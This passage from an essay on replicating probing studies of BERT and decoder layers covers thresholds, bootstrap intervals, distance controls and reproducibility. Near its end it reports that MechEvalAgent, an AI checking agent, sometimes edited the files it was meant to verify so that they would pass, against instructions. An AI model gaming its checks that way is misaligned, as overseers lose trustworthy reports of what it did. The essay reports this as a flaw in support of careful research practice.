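| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Difference between two clusters found without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
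| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An effect of 3.42 means that the odds shift about 31-fold towards the other word, if the logarithm is natural. So, unlike random directions, the directions that linear probes find influence these models' behaviour. This is good evidence that models use some of the information probes find, at least in decoders and for properties with two values.

Distributed alignment search has by far the largest effect, and Arora and colleagues call it the best method. But it can also make a model produce arbitrary outputs, much as a large probe can learn the random labels of a control task. The selectivity column adjusts for this. Arora and colleagues say the adjustment narrows the gap between methods, but in their table it reverses the order, with the linear probe ahead in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. The comparison slightly favours the probe in these models,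 because the paper reports the better of two versions of it.

A direction chosen to separate singular from plural is not necessarily the one the model uses. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference between the class averages and adjusts it to separate the classes as well as possible, under certain assumptions. This adjustment removes nearly all of the direction's effect on the model's behaviour. Estimating the adjustment from 400 examples is difficult when vectors are wide, but the method did just as badly on the smallest model.

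The averaged scores do not show at which layers an intervention works, so they can't test the order in which linguistic properties appear across BERT's layers. The effects for individual layers could test it if researchers applied the same method to several properties in one model. They would need to follow more than one word, because Arora and colleagues found that information moves between words in several steps in two of the harder tasks. The results might also vary with the model. According to *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Tucker, Qian and Levy found in 2021 that changing the syntactic information identified by a probe could predictably alter a model's behaviour, but not reliably across models and probes.

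### Predicting the vectors from linguistic features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a model's vectors from a list of known features. They then leave out one group of features, fit the regression again and measure how much more of the variation in the vectors goes unexplained:

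$$\text{contribution of } F = R^2_{\text{all features}} - R^2_{\text{all except } F}$$

Unlike ordinary probe scores, measuring how much each feature contributes to the vectors puts different features on a common scale. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet the sounds contributed more to the vectors than the speaker did. After researchers fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, a probe could still read the sounds from its top layers, although they contributed almost nothing to the vectors there.

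For BERT-base, the syntactic features included part of speech, dependency relation and depth in the tree. The lexical features were fastText's context-free word vectors. Each group made its own contribution at every layer, and the lexical contribution was always larger. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT's syntactic information is not just a by-product of word identity. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, gave similar results.

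The fastText vectors may be too weak a control for that conclusion. A linear classifier predicted only 63% of part-of-speech tags from them, whereas probes on BERT's starting vectors score about 88. The syntactic labels may therefore add information about the word that fastText lacks. A stricter test would use BERT's starting vectors as the lexical features.

The larger lexical contribution is also uncertain, because fastText represents each word with 100 numbers. When the researchers reduced these to 25 in a speech model, the lexical contribution fell to 57% of its original size. They advise relying more on comparisons of the same feature across models than on rankings of different features.

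The encoding probe estimates how much of a layer's variation a property accounts for once other known features are in the regression. A study could report this estimate for a reference finding, next to the usual accuracy curve, to distinguish a layer where syntax accounts for much of the variation from one where a probe can merely read it. In decoders such as Pythia, researchers would first have to rescale the vectors, or a few extreme activations would dominate the result. The method is still observational, so a large contribution does not show that the model uses the property.

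## How to specify a replication so that it can fail

De Vries and colleagues concluded that their Dutch and multilingual models "roughly exhibit the same classic pipeline" as the English BERT. They may well be right, but they did not say how much the order would have to differ to count as a different pipeline. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals need clear criteria for success or failure. They are writing about debugging, but claims about layers need such criteria just as much.

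Suppose a researcher wants to know whether part of speech becomes decodable earlier than coreference in a 32-layer decoder such as Llama-3.1-8B. Tenney and colleagues reported that part of speech came first and coreference last in BERT. If any of their order carries over to decoders, the gap between these two should be the easiest part to find.

### The claim and the smallest difference that counts

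The researcher first needs a definition of "becomes decodable" that gives one number per task. The best layer means little when a curve is flat, the expected layer depends heavily on small gains near the top, and mixing weights depend on the length of the vectors. One alternative is to train a separate probe on each layer and find the first layer that achieves three quarters of the task's total improvement over the starting vectors:

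$$d_T = \frac{1}{L}\,\min\Big\{\ell : S_T(\ell) \ge S_T(0) + 0.75\,\big(S_T^{\max} - S_T(0)\big)\Big\}, \qquad \Delta = d_{\text{coref}} - d_{\text{POS}}$$

$S_T(\ell)$ is the score for task $T$ at layer $\ell$, $S_T^{\max}$ is the task's best score, and $L$ is the number of layers. The gap $\Delta$ is positive if part of speech comes first. Here are some invented scores:

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
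|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| Coreference | 76.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |

Part of speech improves by 10 points in total, so its threshold is 93.5, which it reaches at layer 4. Coreference reaches its threshold of 88 at layer 12. The relative depths are 0.125 and 0.375, and the gap is 0.25.

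Three quarters is a compromise. A much lower threshold would mostly pick up easy examples that probes can guess from shallow cues in the first few layers. A much higher one would fall where the curve is nearly flat. At 98% of the improvement, for instance, part of speech would cross at layer 12, and raising the threshold by 0.2 points would move the crossing to layer 16.

The smallest gap that counts could be 0.1 of the model's depth, or about three of the 32 layers, because a smaller gap could easily come from the labels or the sentences. In a 12-layer BERT, changing only the label scheme moved semantic roles by 1.2 layers. Slobodkin and colleagues changed the difference between two tasks in BERT-base by 1.24 layers just by giving both tasks test examples with the same range of lengths. Each shift is about 0.1 of the model's depth.

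The researcher then writes down what each result would mean before running the decoder:

| 95% interval for the gap | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.1 | 0.16 to 0.33 | The claim holds for this model |
| Entirely below 0.1 | −0.06 to 0.07 | The claim fails for this model |
| Includes 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.19 | Undecided |

Without the minimum gap, the second row would be almost impossible to reach. An interval around zero would count as "no significant difference", and the researcher could always say that a larger study might find one.

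### How often an order matches by chance

With only two tasks, a random order matches the predicted order half the time. More tasks make the test stricter, but a lenient definition of a match quickly cancels this gain.

| Tasks or bands in order | Exact match by chance | Match by chance if one neighbouring pair may swap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | Always |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 24 |

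A random order would match the familiar three-part summary of BERT (surface, then syntax, then meaning) one time in six. It would match the five-task sequence from part of speech to coreference only one time in 120. But if "roughly the same order" allows up to two pairs of tasks to be the wrong way round, 14 of the 120 possible orders qualify, or about one in nine.

Trying several analyses has a similar effect. If four independent analyses each had a one-in-six chance of producing the three bands, at least one would produce them 52% of the time. Analyses of the same model are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but a researcher who reports only the analysis that produced the bands still overstates the evidence.

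Even if all five tasks fall in the predicted order, the result rules out only a random order. The tasks could also fall in that order because the later ones are harder, or because their gains are spread more evenly over the layers, as Niu and colleagues found in BERT-large.

By the same arithmetic, the best-known objection to the pipeline is weaker than it may sound. By varying the lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce only 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of their seven tasks, or about 4%. The tasks also did not include part of speech, so the study does not test the claim in this example.

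### Running BERT first

The researcher runs BERT-base through the new code before testing the decoder. Using the same procedure for both models, as Li and Subramani did for BERT and Llama in one study, is safer than comparing a new decoder with numbers from 2019.

The first purpose of this run is to check the code against published scores. For part of speech, the original edge-probing study reported 96.7 with all layers averaged and 88.4 from the starting vectors. A later reproduction got 97.5, so a tolerance of one point around 96.7 seems reasonable. This check requires the original's averaged-layer probe, even if the new study does not otherwise use it.

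Coreference is harder because the scores from the same two studies differ by 5.5 points, and a tolerance wide enough to include both would let serious bugs through. If the old code still runs, the researcher can run the old and new code on the same few hundred examples and compare their predictions one by one. The evaluation sentences also need to match. The summary scores that Tenney and colleagues plotted come from the development set, not the test set.

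The second purpose is to check the new measure. If the three-quarters rule doesn't put part of speech at least 0.1 before coreference in BERT, then either the measure doesn't detect what the original study found or the original finding is fragile. Either way, the decoder's result would be weak evidence about whether BERT's order carries over. The researcher may then revise the measure, as long as they fix the final version before anyone sees the decoder's scores. The revised measure would be a fair test of the decoder, but no longer of BERT.

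A gap of 0.1 is only 1.2 layers in BERT-base. Interpolating linearly between neighbouring layers' scores makes the crossing point less jumpy, and BERT-large has more layers, which gives a finer scale.

### Choosing sentences and controlling for distance

Both tasks should use the same sentences, which removes differences in topic and difficulty. The sample also has to be larger than one might expect. According to Tenney and colleagues, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. At that rate, 2,000 sentences of 20 words would leave only about 4,400 of the 40,000 words to show any effect of context.

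Distance is a more serious problem. Slobodkin and colleagues define an example's context length as the distance between the first and last tokens it involves. In BERT-base, the expected layer for coreference rose as they included longer examples. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities within every range of lengths, but a higher one when they compared only long dependencies (nine tokens or more) with short names (three to five).

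For two tasks with overlapping lengths, they recommend giving both the same distribution:

$$\text{gap}_{1\to 2} = \sum_c \big(E_2(c) - E_1(c)\big)\,P_1(c)$$

$E_1(c)$ and $E_2(c)$ are the expected layers of the two tasks for examples of length $c$, and $P_1(c)$ is the share of the first task's examples with that length. This correction is impossible here because a part-of-speech example is always a single token, while a coreference example always involves two expressions.

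The researcher can instead report coreference separately for distances of 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and at least 9 tokens. As in the original study, the probe can train on all distances together, with only the test set split. If coreference comes late only for distant pairs, the finding is about distance. If it also comes late for the closest pairs, the claim about coreference is much stronger.

### Word pieces and the size of the probe

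The subword rule could be to read the last piece of each word and, for a longer expression, the last piece of its last word. In a decoder, the vector at that piece can reflect the whole expression. The researcher should print and check the chosen piece for a hundred random words, because mistakes here produce no error message. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, a study of rhyme planning, the code measured "self" instead of "myself" because of a wrong assumption about the tokeniser.

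The usual advice to prefer a linear probe is poorly suited to coreference. A linear probe on two joined vectors scores each vector separately and adds the scores. Suppose John–he and Mary–she are correct pairs, and John–she and Mary–he are wrong. The two correct pairs have the same total score as the two wrong pairs, because each total includes every word once. The probe therefore can't score both correct pairs above both wrong ones unless one of the vectors already encodes the match.

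A fairer choice is one small network for both tasks, such as 64 hidden units on top of a learned projection to 128 numbers. The researcher can then repeat the analysis with the simplest workable probe for each task, a linear one for part of speech and a bilinear one (which multiplies the two vectors together) for coreference.

The remaining settings are easier to choose. Five probe seeds per layer are enough to show whether a crossing point is stable. The study also needs an untrained copy of the model and a control task in which each word (or, for coference, each pair of words) is assigned one fixed random label. Because the decoder's vectors can't reflect later words, the researcher should also repeat each sentence within the same input and probe the second copy. If part of speech comes early only in that version, the replication probably failed because of the missing context.

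### What Probe-Ably tried to standardise

This design needs 330 probes for the decoder (33 sets of vectors, two tasks and five seeds). The control labels and the untrained copy bring the total to 990, and BERT-base adds another 390. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) presented Probe-Ably, a software framework for running such experiments.

Probe-Ably takes a file of vectors, a file of labels and a configuration file that records the data split, the types of probe and the training settings. It trains probes over a range of sizes, generates a control task, calculates selectivity and plots the results. For linear probes, it controls size by adding a penalty to the training loss:

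$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(t^{(i)} \mid \mathbf{h}^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\,\lVert W\rVert_*$$

The first term measures how badly the probe predicts the labels $t^{(i)}$ from the vectors $\mathbf{h}^{(i)}$. The nuclear norm $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of the probe's weight matrix. Raising $\lambda$ pushes the probe to use fewer directions in the vectors.

Ferreira and colleagues advise readers to trust a comparison between models more if it holds across many probe sizes, and to compare vectors of the same width where possible. They warn that narrower vectors may reach their best accuracy with simpler probes and so look better than they are. This difference in width is a problem for anyone comparing BERT-base with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose vectors are more than five times as wide.

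Probe-Ably leaves two gaps that matter for replication. First, it receives finished vectors, so it does not standardise the earlier choice of layer outputs, word pieces and averages. Second, if the user supplies no control task, it assigns random labels to the examples, which is a valid control only if each word keeps one label throughout. The paper's demonstration avoids this second problem by using Hewitt and Liang's original control.

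That demonstration probes each layer of BERT for part of speech, over 50 runs. Ferreira and colleagues say the result is consistent with the finding that syntactic features are more prevalent in BERT's earlier layers. But the demonstration covers only one task, so it could not have shown whether part of speech appears in earlier layers than any other feature.

### From test sentences to an interval

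The researcher saves every probe's prediction for every test item. A program then resamples the test sentences with replacement 10,000 times, each time drawing one of the five probe seeds and recalculating both curves, both crossing points and the gap. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval, which reflects variation between seeds as well as between test sentences.

The program has to draw whole sentences, not separate words or pairs. A sentence with five expressions contains ten coreference pairs, and one misread expression can cause errors in four of them. Treating the ten pairs as independent would make the interval too narrow. Using the same draw for both tasks also keeps them comparable when a sample contains many difficult sentences.

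The highest of 33 noisy scores tends to be too high. To get the best score in the formula, the researcher can instead choose the best layer for each task on development sentences and use that layer's score on the test sentences.

Use a pilot on BERT to work out how many sentences the study needs. An interval narrows roughly with the square root of the sample size. If 500 sentences give a margin of ±0.15, about 2,000 should give ±0.075, which is narrow enough to rule out a gap of 0.1 when the true gap is zero.

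*Planning or Improvisation?* shows why this calculation is worth doing. The study examines features, directions that a separate network extracts from a model's activations, rather than linguistic probes. Anthropic researchers had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line, and that the plan is active at the preceding line break. In 25 poems, injecting a different planned word made 70% of lines end with that word.

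The follow-up study used four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. As in the original, the injection worked at only one position, but this position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. In a further test, the models composed 8,640 whole lines. An injection at the line break often changed the first word of the line but did not redirect the rhyme. The test could have detected redirected rhymes in as few as 1.3 to 6.1% of lines, depending on the model. It therefore rules out an effect anywhere near 70% in these models, but it does not rule out a very small effect or planning in a much larger model.

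The study had also fixed its success criterion in advance, but the criterion was flawed. It counted any line that ended in the injected rhyme group, even if the injection had simply inserted the injected word into the line. On one Gemma model, the count rose from 21 to 38 of 720 lines. Excluding lines that contained the injected word, it fell from 17 to 0. The paper reports both counts and labels the second exploratory, which is a sensible way to handle a flaw found too late.

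### Would another reasonable analysis agree?

Resampling sentences does not capture the uncertainty from the researcher's own choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this uncertainty for circuits, the sets of internal connections that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. The study covered only one model, GPT-2 Small, and one task, and did not examine linguistic probes.

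Mahale varied seven settings, using only options from published code, and had a fixed program turn each circuit into a short statement about the model. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to the late layers.

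Some of this disagreement concerned the circuit's size. Among circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which part of the network mattered. The seed determined the sample of prompts in this study, and holding it fixed lowered the overall disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points. Repeating a single analysis with new seeds would therefore have missed almost all of the disagreement.

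Probing might be more stable than this, and a replication can find out cheaply by using the same measure of disagreement:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

$N$ is the number of analyses, and $n_c$ is the number that reach verdict $c$. In the part-of-speech example, the researcher could combine three thresholds, two subword rules, two kinds of probe, and scores with or without the control subtracted, which makes 24 analyses. If 18 support the claim, 4 are undecided and 2 reject it, $F$ is 0.42, although 75% of the analyses reach the same verdict. A report should give both figures and say which analysis was the main one.

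### More models, but from how many families?

Testing eight Llama models is not the same as testing eight independent models. Models of one family share a design and often a tokeniser and much of their training text. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

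independent models. For 12 models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8, that is 12/3.4, or about 3.5.

A resampling program should therefore draw families first and then models within them. With only three families, even this gives an unreliable interval, so it is better to show each family's result separately. If the direction of the gap were random in each family, all three would match the prediction one time in eight. With five families, all five would match one time in 32, so adding two families would strengthen the evidence more than adding many more sizes of Llama.

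### Corpora, old code and model files

Tenney and colleagues took both tasks from OntoNotes 5.0, which the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes under licence, so some researchers may be unable to get the data. A researcher without access can use another collection, but it may define coreference differently. The study then becomes a generalisation test, and the researcher has to probe BERT on the new data too. Researchers with access can't freely republish the sentences, but they can publish sentence identifiers and predictions.

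The original code is part of jiant, a toolkit more than seven years old that was written for older versions of other software. In 2021, Slobodkin and colleagues described their settings as jiant's defaults. Defaults can change between versions, so a paper needs to list the actual values.

The missing layer scores cause the most trouble for comparisons. Tenney and colleagues published the gains only as unlabelled charts, so researchers who get different results can't tell whether they differ by half a point at one layer or by five points at every layer.

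Graichen and colleagues found the same problem across the literature and ask researchers to report complete data. Many of the papers they reviewed gave incomplete information about models and methods, and only 11 of the 25 papers that reported scores on the BLiMP grammar test broke them down by category. For a layer study, complete data would mean the score for each task, layer, seed and control, preferably with the individual predictions. Other researchers could then try a different threshold without training any probes.

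The researcher should also record the model file's version and checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes), because a name such as "Llama-3.1-8B" does not identify an exact file. Some models require users to accept a licence before downloading them. Results can differ even when the weights are identical. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, changes in the surrounding software moved one probability from 0.777 to 0.687.

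The same paper describes an error that is also easy to make in probing. Earlier code had read the model's activations at the wrong point inside a layer, where three rhyme features appeared active, at 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. At the correct point, all three were exactly zero. "The hidden state after layer 32" may also refer to two different points, before or after the model's final rescaling.

### Having an AI agent rerun the study

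An AI agent can catch some of these problems before publication. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which reads a study's report, runs its code and tries to repeat its results. They tested it on 30 pieces of research on models' internal mechanisms, 20 of them produced by AI agents. None of the 30 was a linguistic probing study.

More than 90% had at least one failure under reproducibility. That figure sounds worse than it is because a single failed item in any of three runs was enough, and the checklist for code included redundancy. It does not estimate how many published findings are wrong. But some failures were serious. One report gave a correlation of 0.66 that became 0.72 in the rerun, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. A human-written project reported a probe analysis but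 did not include the code for training the probes.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, plus 51 that they had missed. The reviewers took 2.2 hours per study on average, while the agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for agent-written research and about an hour for human projects. Without access to running code, the agent's average agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the reviewers were three of the paper's authors and only one of them checked each study.

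The agent also sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and tracked every change. A researcher who uses such an agent on a probing study should give it a read-only copy of the code and the written criteria for failure. The agent should recalculate the gap twice, once from the saved predictions and once from newly trained probes. If only the newly trained probes give a different gap, the fault is probably in the probes, the vectors or the software rather than the statistics.
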